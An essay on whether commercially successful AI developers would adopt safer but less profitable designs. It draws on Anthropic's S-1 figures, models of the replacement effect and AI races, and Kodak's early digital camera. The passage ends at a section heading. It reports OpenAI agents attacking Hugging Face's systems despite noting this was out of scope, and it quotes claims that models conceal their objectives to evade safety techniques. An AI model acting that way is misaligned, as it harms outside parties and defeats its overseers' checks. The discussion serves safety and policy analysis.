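# Would commercially successful AI developers adopt safer designs that undercut their own products?

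## What the question means and why it arises

AI developers sell access to large models and, increasingly, to agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing software, with little supervision. Suppose a developer that earns billions of dollars a year from capable agents learns of another way to build them. People could understand or control the new agents more easily, but the agents would do less or cost more to run. Most of the buyers would be customers who already pay for the old agents. Would the developer sell the new ones?

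The general problem is an old one in economics and business history. An incumbent, a firm already earning money from a product, can lose by introducing a better one if it takes sales from the old one. An entrant, a firm trying to get into the market, has no existing sales to lose. This becomes a public concern when the product a firm holds back is the safer one, because people who bought neither product may be harmed.

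### What leading developers sell

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the developers of frontier models, the most capable models of the day. Anthropic made its accounts public on 26 October 2026, when it filed an S-1, the registration statement that US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) describes the three products in the filing, all built on the company's Claude models. Other companies build their own applications on the Claude Platform. Claude Code is an agent that plans, writes, tests and debugs software. Claude Cowork does office work by reading files, operating other programs and working through multi-step tasks.

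Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). In the third quarter alone, revenue was about $17 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*). By the end of October, its run rate, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year, was about $81 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*).

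Most of this money comes from businesses. About 11,900 customers each spent more than $100,000 in the year to September, up from about 950 a year before. *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, covers the notes to the accounts. About 80% of first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage, and about 20% from subscriptions. Billing by usage favours agents, which do far more work per user than a chat window does. In the third quarter, business users on the Enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average, while the top 5% of those who did spent about 20 times as much, or roughly $1,500. This compares the heaviest-spending programmers with ordinary office workers, so it overstates what a typical customer pays for an agent's independence. Still, a system that only gave advice would compete for the cheaper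 kind of use.

Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, estimates that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less. Part of that share reflects customers moving to new models as they appear and developers retiring old ones, so it doesn't show how many customers would have left if no new model had come out. The third quarter is a better test of how much revenue depends on being at the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, attributes a slower quarter largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with those of OpenAI and others, though he also mentions data-retention terms that put customers off and a possible seasonal dip. Revenue still rose 45% from the previous quarter, so customers evidently do not leave as soon as a developer falls behind. One slow quarter cannot show how they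 would respond to a design that was a year or more behind.

Anthropic also has to pay for computing. Tully counts seven contracts worth $630 billion, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel, so it must pay for that capacity whether or not customers use it. A later filing put all purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, with about half due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. Switching to a product that earned less from each customer would not reduce these commitments.

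### Safer designs and added safeguards

Developers already spend money on safety, mostly on added safeguards, which are filters, monitors or training steps that a developer adds to an existing system without changing its basic design. A safer design is an AI system that a developer builds differently from the start so that people can understand or control it better. Either can carry an alignment tax, which is the capability, speed or money that a developer gives up to make a system safer. But a safer design may also replace the developer's existing product, while a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons leaves the rest of the product and its sales mostly intact.

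Interest in different designs comes from how developers make the current ones. In *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, says that developers cannot specify a model's behaviour as programmers do with ordinary software: "you're sort of growing it." They then test the result to see what it does. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Investigators later read one agent's reasoning, which included the words "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope." The agent went ahead anyway, on the grounds that the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same.

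Investigators could find that sentence because the agent reasoned in text. Readable reasoning is one of three families of safer design, and the closest to current products. A reasoning model works through a problem in a written chain of thought before answering, and people or other models can check what it wrote. A developer that chose this design would keep the reasoning in text even if opaque reasoning, which is long reasoning done in the model's internal numbers, turned out to be faster or more capable.

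A system is interpretable by construction if its developers build it so that people can identify and read the parts that produce an answer. In most interpretability research at the large companies, researchers instead train an ordinary model first and then try to work out what is going on inside it.

Non-agentic AI makes predictions, explains things or answers questions, but does not pursue goals by acting in the world. If a company's software had a fault, a non-agentic AI might explain the likely cause and propose a repair, whereas Claude Code would make the repair and test it.

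Readable reasoning is a borderline case between a safer design and an added safeguard, because many models on sale already have some form of it. The commercial question is therefore whether developers would give it up. They would have to adopt the other two families, which is a bigger step for a company that already has a working product.

### When the conflict arises

The problem arises only when a design really is safer, competes for the same customers as the developer's existing agent, and earns less from each of them. It can earn less because its price is lower, customers give it fewer tasks, or it costs more to run. If a safer design earned more, the developer would adopt it out of self-interest. Some safety improvements surely do earn more, because a business does not want an agent that breaks into other companies' systems. There is also little conflict if the design appeals to buyers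 who would never have bought the existing agent, such as a hospital that forbids autonomous software, because the developer then gains a second line of business.

Whether a particular design meets these conditions is an empirical question, and the answer can change, for example as running costs fall. A less capable system may be good enough for most of what a customer wants, in which case the developer gives up little by offering it.

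Lower earnings do not rule out adoption, either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. The law allows these directors to accept a smaller profit for the sake of safety but does not require them to.

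### Four reasons not to adopt a design

A developer that turns down a safer design may have any of four reasons, or several at once.

One consideration is cannibalization, in which a firm's new product takes sales from its existing one. This weakens an incumbent's incentive to release the new product, because part of the new profit only replaces profit the firm already has. Economists call this the replacement effect. AI developers do not avoid cannibalization in general. They replace their own models every few months, and Rijo quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Claude Opus 5. Anthropic bills mostly by use, so it accepted less money for the same task. It presumably expected customers to bring more tasks, or to leave for a cheaper rival if it kept its prices up. A safer design that did less would neither attract more tasks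 nor keep customers from leaving.

Rivalry also discourages developers from adopting safer but less capable designs, because customers would leave for a competitor's product. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, describes the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to keep releasing better models in order to justify the valuations at which they hope to sell shares. They also have to keep customers from moving to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often more cheaply. If Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 correctly, the company will place outside evaluators inside the company, but it will take the other steps in a plan called "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry does. That concerns the speed of development, but the same reasoning applies to the choice of design. There is some evidence that developers can resist this pressure. VandeHei and Allen report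 that OpenAI slowed its most advanced training after the Hugging Face attack to put stronger security in place, though this followed a public failure and had a limited purpose.

The third reason is that the developer may doubt that the design works or that it is safer. This doubt can be honest, since many proposed designs exist only as small research systems and a chain of thought may not reveal everything that drives a model's behaviour. It may also become harder to resolve. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". If developers cannot measure well how safe their present models are, they will have trouble showing that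 a different design is safer.

The last reason is that selling a new product as the safe one suggests the old one was not, which injured people, regulators and nervous customers may notice. This concern applies in AI even though companies there talk freely about danger. According to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic's S-1 includes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and its 18 summary risks include models that behave in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". But warnings in a prospectus protect the company, because shareholders who were warned find it harder to sue. A statement that advanced AI in general is dangerous also gives an injured person little to use in court, whereas a statement that last year's agent was more dangerous than a design the company already had available would be much more useful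 to them.

Cannibalization and rivalry are easy to confuse, because in both cases the developer rejects a safer design to protect its revenue. To see the difference, suppose a developer makes $100 a month from each customer of its agent and would make $70 from each customer of a safer design. In cannibalization, the first case, some customers would prefer the safer design if they could buy it. The developer would lose $30 a month on each one who switched, so it would rather not offer the safer design, but an entrant would gain $70 on each. The remedy is to help the entrant, by funding it or keeping incumbents from buying it, or to pay the incumbent enough to cover the $30 loss.

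Now suppose that customers want the more capable agent and that several rivals sell one. If the developer withdraws its agent and offers only the safer design, its customers leave and it loses the whole $100. An entrant with the same safer design would do badly too. This problem is rivalry, and more competitors selling capable agents would make it worse. A legal standard or an agreement among developers would help because it would apply to every seller at once, and so would a change in what buyers ask for. A government that mistook rivalry for cannibalization might spend heavily on new firms that, after a year or two, were selling the same agents as everyone else.

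Resolving developers' doubts about whether a safer design works would take better tests and money to build the design at a realistic scale. Developers may also worry that adopting it would amount to admitting their existing product is unsafe, a risk that depends mostly on how courts and regulators treat a company that improves its product.

### Suppression, delay and ordinary rejection

Any of these reasons can leave buyers without the safer design, and they can look the same from outside. That makes it easy to accuse a firm of suppression, so the word needs a narrow meaning. A firm suppresses a design when it believes the design works and acts to keep it off the market. It might conceal its own research, hold a patent without using or licensing it, or make a killer acquisition, which means buying another firm to end a project that threatens the buyer's own product.

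Delay means that a firm could sell the design and intends to eventually, but waits to protect its earnings from the existing product. Time spent on testing or building a factory does not count. Because the distinction depends on the firm's motive, the evidence usually has to come from internal documents or from a release date that fits the old product's earnings suspiciously well. Even a short delay would matter in AI, because a year covers about two generations of models at the pace of replacement that Azhar describes.

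Ordinary rejection is by far the most common of the three in any industry. A firm looks at a design, concludes that it does not work well enough or that too few customers would pay for it, and spends its money elsewhere. It hides nothing and leaves others free to try the design. Rejection can still do harm, because the firm may be wrong, or it may be right about its customers while other people bear the risk. Declining a safer design purely out of rivalry also counts as ordinary rejection, however bad the outcome, unless the developer acts to stop others from selling the design.

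A developer's options depend on whether a safer design comes from outside researchers or from its own laboratories. If outside researchers have already published the design, the developer cannot conceal it, though it can ignore it, hire the people who know how to build it, or buy a firm that tries to build it. The developer can conceal what its own laboratories find, and outsiders would then have no way of knowing there was anything to ask about.

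## What economic models predict

Since the 1960s, economists have asked whether a firm that already dominates a market has more or less reason to innovate than a newcomer. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of this work, defines a firm's incentive to innovate as the profit it can earn if it invests in research minus the profit it would earn if it did not. The models differ mainly in how much a firm would earn without investing, since it may keep all its existing profit or lose most of it to a competitor.

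### The replacement effect

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow compared what a new, cheaper process for making an existing product is worth to a monopolist that no other firm can challenge and to an outside inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. Suppose buyers will pay a price of P = 100 − Q, where Q is the number of units on sale, so they buy 20 units at a price of 80 and 40 units at 60. The new process lowers the cost of making a unit from 60 to 40.

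With the old process, the monopolist does best by charging 80. It sells 20 units at a margin of 20, for a profit of 400. With the new process, it charges 70 and sells 30 units at a margin of 30, for a profit of 900, so the invention adds 500 to its profit.

In the competitive industry, firms using the old process undercut each other until the price falls to their cost of 60, and they earn only a normal return. The inventor can charge them a royalty of 20 a unit for the new process, since at any higher royalty they would go back to the old one. The industry still sells 40 units at 60, and the inventor collects 800.

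The monopolist would earn 900 with the invention and the inventor would earn 800. But the monopolist already earns 400, so it would gain only 500, a weaker incentive known as the replacement effect. If the research cost 600, only the inventor would pay for it.

Arrow assumed a perfect and permanent patent on a cheaper process. A safer AI design is a new product, and for new products it is less certain that an entrant has a stronger incentive to innovate than a monopolist. Gilbert points out that a firm with two products can sell each one to the customers who will pay most for it, which an entrant with one product cannot do. *Product Innovation Incentives* models a new product that is an imperfect substitute for the old one. In that model, a monopolist gains more from adding the new product than an entrant would gain from selling it in competition with the old one if, and only if, the new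 product has the higher quality. Most customers would presumably regard a safer agent that did less as lower in quality, in which case the entrant would have the stronger incentive, as in Arrow's example.

That changes if many firms already sell the old product at cost. The entrant then has to price so low that the two-product monopolist always has more to gain. A start-up with a safer design would therefore do better against one highly profitable developer than against several whose competition had driven prices down to cost.

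### When a rival could get the invention first

Arrow's monopolist faces no threat from rivals. In Richard Gilbert and David Newbery's 1982 model, by contrast, an incumbent and an entrant compete for a single patent, and whichever spends more on research is certain to win it.

Suppose the entrant in the example above wins the new process, so it makes units for 40 while the incumbent still makes them for 60. If each firm chooses its output while taking the other's as given (Cournot competition), the price settles at about 67. The entrant earns about 711 and the incumbent about 44.

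| Seller | Unit cost | Price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist, old process | 60 | 80 | 20 | 400 |
| Monopolist, new process | 40 | 70 | 30 | 900 |
| Competitive industry with a licence | 40, plus a royalty of 20 | 60 | 40 | 800, all to the inventor |
| Entrant with the new process | 40 | 67 | 27 | 711 |
| Incumbent facing that entrant, old process | 60 | 67 | 7 | 44 |

The incumbent now compares a profit of 900 with one of 44, where before it compared 900 with 400. Exclusive rights are therefore worth about 856 to the incumbent but only about 711 to the entrant, so the incumbent can outbid the entrant, which is called pre-emption. The incumbent values the rights more because competition reduces total profit. Two competing sellers together earn about 756, which is 144 less than the monopolist's 900.

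At these numbers the incumbent would use the process it had bought, unless switching to it cost more than 500. It has more reason to shelve an invention that is hardly better than its current one. Suppose the entrant wants to buy the patent on a different process that also costs 60 a unit. The incumbent would gain nothing by using that process. But if the entrant had it, each firm would earn about 178. The incumbent would therefore pay up to 222 for the patent to keep earning 400, while the entrant would pay at most 178, so the incumbent would buy the patent and leave it unused. A safer AI design could be in the same position if it earned its owner no more than the existing product but would reduce the owner's profit if a competitor had it.

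Gilbert lists several strong assumptions that pre-emption needs, including that the patent gives complete protection and that an entrant has no other way into the market. Neither describes AI well, because researchers publish many of their methods and a developer that bought one start-up could not stop the next from trying something similar. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the result depends on firms being unable to transfer patents. If firms can transfer them, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race. The incumbent may still end up with the patent, since in the example it would be worth 144 more to the incumbent than to the entrant.

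Jennifer Reinganum's 1983 model changed another assumption, so that spending more raises a firm's chance of success but doesn't guarantee it. The replacement effect then returns, at least for what Arrow called a drastic invention, one so good that the old process can no longer compete. A process that cut the unit cost to 10 would be drastic here, because its owner would charge 55, which is less than the old cost of 60, and earn 2,025. An entrant that succeeds gains the whole 2,025. The incumbent gains that much only if the entrant would otherwise have been certain to succeed. If no one else would have succeeded, the incumbent gains 1,625, because it would have kept its old profit of 400. If the entrant might have succeeded, the incumbent's gain is between these two figures. This is still less than the entrant's gain, so the incumbent spends less on research. It keeps earning its old profit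 until someone succeeds, and its own research would end that profit sooner.

For more modest inventions, whether the incumbent gains more than an entrant depends on how likely a rival is to succeed. The process that lowers the cost from 60 to 40 is worth 500 to the incumbent if no rival would find it and 856 if one certainly would. In a simple one-period calculation, the incumbent's gain exceeds the entrant's gain of 711 once the chance of a rival's success is above about 59%. Gilbert reports numerical examples of the full model in which an incumbent invests at more than twice the entrant's rate when the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one.

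### Following the best customers

All these models assume that managers know roughly what each product would earn and choose the more profitable one. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued that many well-run, established companies lost their markets because they invested in what their most profitable customers asked for. In such companies, projects for small or low-margin markets fail to get staff and budget, often long before anyone senior compares the profits.

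Christensen's main evidence came from disk drives. In the early 1980s, firms that made 8-inch drives for minicomputers listened to computer makers who wanted more storage. The new 5.25-inch drives held too little for those customers, and the firms that sold them to makers of desktop computers were mostly new. The small drives then improved until they held enough for minicomputers too, and many of the older firms could not catch up. Christensen called a product disruptive if it is worse by the measure that the main customers use but has some other quality that appeals to buyers whom the established firms neglect.

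The replacement effect and Christensen's theory can both explain why an incumbent holds back a new product, but in Christensen's account the firm is making a mistake. An incumbent that holds back a product because of the replacement effect is maximizing its profit, and better information would not change its decision. A firm of the kind Christensen described might have earned more by adopting the new product. He advised such firms to set up a small, separate unit that could sustain itself on small orders.

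A safer AI design fits the beginning of his story quite well. It does less of what the heaviest users of agents pay for, and its first buyers might be organizations that care more about inspecting a system's reasoning. Whether the rest would follow is less clear. The small drives succeeded because they improved faster than the needs of minicomputer makers grew. A safer design would likewise have to become good enough for most work while customers lost interest in further gains at the frontier. Anthropic's slower third quarter of 2026, which one commentator attributed largely to its models comparing less well with rivals', suggests many business customers still care about those gains.

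### A safer AI product in numbers

Suppose an AI developer has 100 customers for its agent and earns a margin of 10 on each, or 1,000 in all. It could launch a safer product with a margin of 7. Sixty of its current customers would switch to the safer product, and 20 new customers would buy it. The firm would then earn 400 from the 40 customers who stayed with the old agent and 560 from the 80 who bought the safer one. Its total would fall to 960, so it holds the safer product back.

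The firm would get back to 1,000 with a margin of 7.50 on the safer product, or with about 26 new customers instead of 20. The decision is close enough that small errors in a sales forecast could change it.

Now suppose that a rival will sell the safer product if the firm does not, and will take the same 60 customers. Holding back then leaves the firm with a profit of 400. Launching still brings 960 if it keeps the rival out, so the firm launches. Each percentage point of risk that a rival appears lowers the expected profit from holding back by 6. Launching brings 40 less than holding back would with no rival, so it becomes the better choice once the risk reaches about 7%.

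This makes the replacement effect look fragile wherever a rival might enter, but the firm could also finish the safer product, keep it in reserve and release it only when a rival appears. If it can release the product within a few weeks, it earns 1,000 in the meantime and loses little afterwards. A rival that expected this response would have less reason to enter.

The firm could also buy the rival, whose business would earn 560 from the 60 customers who switch and the 20 new ones. Buying the rival and closing it would raise the firm's earnings from 400 back to 1,000, a gain of 600. Buying it and continuing to sell the safer product would raise them to only 960, a gain of 560. So the firm can pay the rival's owners more than their business would earn and still profit, but only if it shuts the product down. This is called a killer acquisition. The firm's profit on it would be at most 40, the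 same amount it stood to gain by holding the product back itself. The strategy fails if another start-up can offer a safer product a month later, or if a competition authority blocks the purchase.

These figures exclude harm to people who bought neither product. Suppose each customer of the old agent exposes outsiders to an expected harm of 1, and the safer product exposes them to none. Moving 60 customers to the safer product would then prevent 60 in harm and cost the firm 40 in profit. If the firm had to pay for the harm, it would earn 900 by holding the safer product back and 920 by launching it. A small liability can change a close decision, but it would not persuade a firm to launch a design that cost it half its profit.

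### When buyers cannot observe safety

The 60 customers switch only because they can tell that the new product is safer. Many buyers of AI could not tell, because they can see what an agent does on ordinary tasks but not easily how it would behave in a rare situation that has not come up yet.

Suppose the safer agent earns 3 less per customer because it costs more to run, and buyers have no evidence of its safety except the developer's claim. If buyers believe such claims, the developer can call its ordinary agent safe, keep all 100 customers at a margin of 10 and win the 20 new ones, earning 1,200 instead of the 960 it would earn by offering the safer agent. Once buyers learn that anyone can make the claim, they ignore it. They then see two agents at the same price, one of which may do less, so the 60 customers who would have switched to the safer agent keep the ordinary one.

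George Akerlof described a similar problem with used cars in 1970. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones will pay only for an average car, so owners of good cars stop offering them. In the AI example, buyers who cannot tell which product is safer will not leave the developer's current product for a safer one, whether the developer or a rival sells it, so no company has a commercial reason to build one.

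Tests that buyers trusted would bring the 60 customers back, but the developer would again earn less by launching (960) than by holding back (1,000). Better information helps most when a rival is also ready to use it.

### Models of competition between AI developers

Economists have recently built models specifically of AI competition. In most of them, rival developers decide how careful to be or how fast to go, not whether to undercut their own products.

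**Ordinary failures.** *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a large language model and several competing companies that use it, such as travel agencies with a customer chatbot. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs, but it sometimes gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency bears the bad publicity or the fine. The provider first decides how much safety training to pay for, then bargains with each agency over a fee. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

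In a simplified form, an agency's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / n^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, n is the amount of safety data, b sets the cost of accidents and β measures how quickly more data reduces them. If β is ½, four times as much data halves the cost of accidents.

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. Because part of this gain comes from its competitors, Tsoy finds that agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because its training helps every agency but its fees recover only part of the benefit.

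In Tsoy's economic model, competition helps safety because a firm that neglects safety bears the losses from its own accidents. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risk. More safety training also never makes an AI system less useful in the model, so developers do not face the loss of capability that a safer design might involve.

*AI Safety and Competition*, a Toulouse School of Economics working paper by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), models two firms that each decide whether to release an AI system now or later. Each system may be unsafe. A firm that waits can run a beta test, which is an imperfect check for danger. If a firm releases early, everyone learns for certain whether its system is unsafe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe system before the next period. The firm pays for only part of any harm it causes. Firms that release first get a larger share of the market. Because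 developers build their systems in similar ways, one system is more likely to be unsafe if the other is.

The two firms can fall short of their maximum joint profit in two ways. Both may release too early for fear of coming second, in a race to the bottom. Or one or both may hold back when early release would have been better, hoping to learn from the other's experience without taking the risk. As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, the outcome moves from the race to excessive waiting, and finally to a point where neither firm wants to release first in any case. The race is more likely when the firms' systems are similar, because if one firm's system turns out safe, its rival's probably is too, which makes being first worth more.

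Withdrawing a product is a suitable response when a chatbot gives bad advice or an agent damages files, but not when a system's first serious failure does permanent harm.

**How much to restrain the AI.** Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, comes closest to a choice between designs. Each developer chooses a level x, which stands for how much it lets its AI do independently. A higher x makes the AI more competitive but may cross an unknown threshold that brings disaster on everyone. A developer's expected payoff is

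U = (1 − F) × s × π − F

where F is the probability of catastrophe, s is the developer's chance of winning the competition and π is the value of winning. The loss from a catastrophe has the value 1. Only the least restrained developer's choice affects F.

If one developer is more cautious than its rivals, it lowers its own chance of winning and makes no one safer, because the risk depends only on the most reckless rival. It therefore relaxes its restrictions until they match its rivals'. In any stable outcome where developers don't choose randomly, they all pick the same level of restriction, and the developer that most wants to win determines which levels are possible.

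How far developers loosen their restrictions depends largely on how much a small lead improves their chance of winning. Polborn measures this with an exponent, α, applied to each developer's x. If one of two developers has an x 10% higher than the other's, it wins about 52% of the time when α is 1 and about 72% when α is 10. When α is high enough, all developers drop their restrictions entirely, even if each fears a catastrophe far more than it values winning.

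*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but slows the firm down. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

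The model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI. Above that number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article from the university's public-policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

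*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) assumes that a catastrophe would cost each of two competitors D, and that its probability, q, is the same whichever of them deploys AGI first. Deploying gives a competitor the winner's prize minus qD, and waiting gives it the loser's much smaller prize minus qD. Since qD is subtracted either way, it doesn't affect the choice, and the competitor deploys however large D is. As D grows, competitors still deploy, but the expected value of deploying is negative in more cases. Tan calls these cases the "suicide region".

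The cancellation depends on the rival deploying anyway. If waiting led the rival to wait too, or if the rival were more careful, waiting would reduce the expected loss, and D would matter again. Tan acknowledges that a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), set before the race begins, allows stable cooperation when the harm from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first.

**When to stop.** *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how one firm's restraint can affect another. Two firms keep improving their technology, and each improvement raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Either firm can permanently stop improving its technology and keep selling what it has already built. The risk ends only when both have stopped.

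If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and then prefer to stop too. Competition may still push the technology further than a monopolist would. The limit can disappear if the firms learn of each other's decisions slowly, or if each doubts that the other would ever stop. In the worst cases, neither stops and eventual disaster is certain.

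### Why the models disagree about competition

The models disagree partly because they differ on who is harmed by a failure. In Tsoy's model, an unsafe chatbot harms the company that uses it, so competing developers gain by making theirs safer. In the race models, a reckless firm improves its own chance of winning a prize, while everyone suffers if there is a disaster. Both can be true of the same developer. Competition might well lead it to build agents that delete fewer files, because customers notice that, and still discourage a design whose main benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe.

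Two models that Polborn worked on give different results for how the number of competitors affects safety. In his 2025 model, the outcome is least safe with two competitors and gets safer as more enter. In his 2026 model with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more firms make the outcome more dangerous.

In the earlier model, a developer gains from recklessness only if a slightly more powerful AI changes who wins, which is less likely when there are more developers. The benefit of a small advantage is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers. This expression equals 0.25 for two developers, 0.19 for four and 0.09 for ten. In the later model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same resources among more firms shifts the balance towards speed.

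Even in the earlier model, the result is conditional, because each extra competitor also lowers a developer's chance of winning and so leaves it with less to lose in a catastrophe. Polborn's equilibrium condition implies that a third developer reduces the risk only if the developer keenest to win values winning less than avoiding catastrophe (π below 1). If π is above 1, three developers are more dangerous than two. A developer that thought winning was worth almost any risk would have a π above 1, so the two papers disagree less than their summaries suggest.

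They also agree that a single developer would be more careful than two, and Fudenberg and Koh's monopolist likewise stops no later than competing firms would. This conflicts with the earlier models of innovation. A developer without rivals is under no pressure to race, but it also has the strongest replacement effect. In the example with 100 customers, the firm without a rival kept the safer product off the market. Merging AI companies might therefore slow dangerous development but also remove the main commercial reason to sell a safer design.

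### What the models predict about regulation

Several of the models use liability to make developers count harm to others. Choi and colleagues find that a monopolist would release a system at the best time for society if it had to pay the same share of the harm as it kept of the benefit. Suppose a safe system earns the firm 10 and gives customers a further benefit of 30, so the firm keeps a quarter of the total. If an unsafe system caused harm of 100, the firm would then have to pay 25. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would wait too long to release the system.

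Liability of this kind is not enough when there are two firms. It can align their joint interest with society's, but each firm still wants to release first. Reducing the advantage of being first or making the systems less alike would address this, but governments may have few ways to do either, so Choi and colleagues see a case for regulating risky releases directly.

Tan finds that private liability would end the suicide region if it reached 2D, the combined loss of both competitors. No company could pay that much after a catastrophe. Tan replies that liability works beforehand, because a developer cannot tell whether a failure of control will be small or enormous, so fear of paying for small failures makes it more careful about both. That seems reasonable to the extent that small and enormous failures have the same causes, but a developer cannot lose more than it owns, so it would still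 have too little reason to avoid the largest risks. Tan's other remedy is for the winner to share its prize, so that a developer loses less by coming second.

In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards raise investment, whether they apply to the provider or to the companies that use its system. Strict standards also reduce profits, which could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. An earlier model by Laufer and colleagues (2025) suggested that weak standards could backfire and lower safety. Tsoy does not find this, and attributes the difference to the earlier model, which treats costs more simply and does not directly represent how the companies that use the AI compete with each other or bargain with the provider over fees.

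Limiting computing power could raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on the number of firms. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can let them spend more on safety, so a limit could increase the risk, whereas with many firms a limit is more likely to reduce it. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

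In the same model, developers have a reason to ask for rules. If a firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its rivals slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. A rule for the whole industry can have a similar effect. UChicago Harris also describes how a public AI project could put safety ahead of speed and encourage private firms to be more cautious.

Fudenberg and Koh begin with the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if their competitors did the same. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In the model, whether the firms can stop in time depends largely on how well they can check on each other. If inspection is fast enough, both eventually stop, and the average distance they go beyond the limit shrinks roughly in proportion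 to the delay in detection. But when the firms only partly trust each other, faster inspection can also do harm, because each may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped when both would otherwise have stopped at once. If inspection is faster still, a firm loses so little by stopping first that it is willing to do so and wait for the other to follow.

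## Company histories: Kodak and film, Bell and the telephone

Economic models can show when an incumbent would gain by holding a product back, but only company records and participants' recollections can show whether managers reason that way. The standard examples are Eastman Kodak and AT&T. Kodak, which made its money from photographic film, invented a digital camera in 1975 and, in the popular story, hid it. AT&T, which owned the Bell telephone system, built an answering machine in 1934 but did not sell one until 1951. The popular stories about both companies are partly true. Neither product had much to do with safety, so these cases are evidence about cannibalization in general.

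### Kodak's first digital camera

Steven Sasson joined a Kodak research laboratory in 1973, straight after a master's degree in electrical engineering. His boss asked him to find out whether a charge-coupled device, a new chip that turns light into electrical signals, was useful for anything. Sasson told PetaPixel, in *How Steve Sasson Invented the Digital Camera*, that he took a lens from a bin of used movie-camera parts. According to IPWatchdog's *The Evolution of Digital Cameras* (2014), he added a cassette recorder and a converter from a Motorola voltmeter, and had a working camera by December 1975.

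Sasson's digital camera weighed eight pounds and was about the size of a toaster. It took black-and-white pictures of 100 by 100 pixels in 16 shades of grey. The exposure lasted a twentieth of a second, but the camera needed another 23 seconds to write the picture to tape, and a separate unit then displayed it on a television. The first portrait was of a technician from down the hall, who said it needed work. Her hair was clear, but her face was static because Sasson had put the bits in the wrong order.

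Sasson showed the camera to managers in a series of meetings in 1976. They asked why anyone would want to take pictures this way when prints were cheap, nobody complained about them and a television showed much less detail. They also asked when consumers might be able to use it, but not how it worked. Kodak's research laboratories told Sasson that a colour picture would need about two million pixels to match 110 film, the poorest format Kodak sold to consumers. His camera had 10,000. Closing that 200-fold gap would take between seven and eight doublings, or about 15 years if chips doubled in capacity every two years. Sasson told the managers it would take 15 to 20 years.

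Kodak's managers were certainly thinking about film. Sasson recalls that it was unpopular to suggest that a company built on film and photographic paper might use neither. But their doubts about the digital camera were reason enough to reject it, and a company with no film business would probably have rejected it too.

Kodak did not hide the camera either. Lloyd and Sasson applied for a patent, *Electronic Still Camera*, in May 1977. Once Kodak received it in December 1978, anyone could read how the camera worked. The fact-checking site Snopes, which rates the popular story a mixture of true and false, notes that the patent later earned Kodak a lot of money.

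### The camera Kodak could have sold

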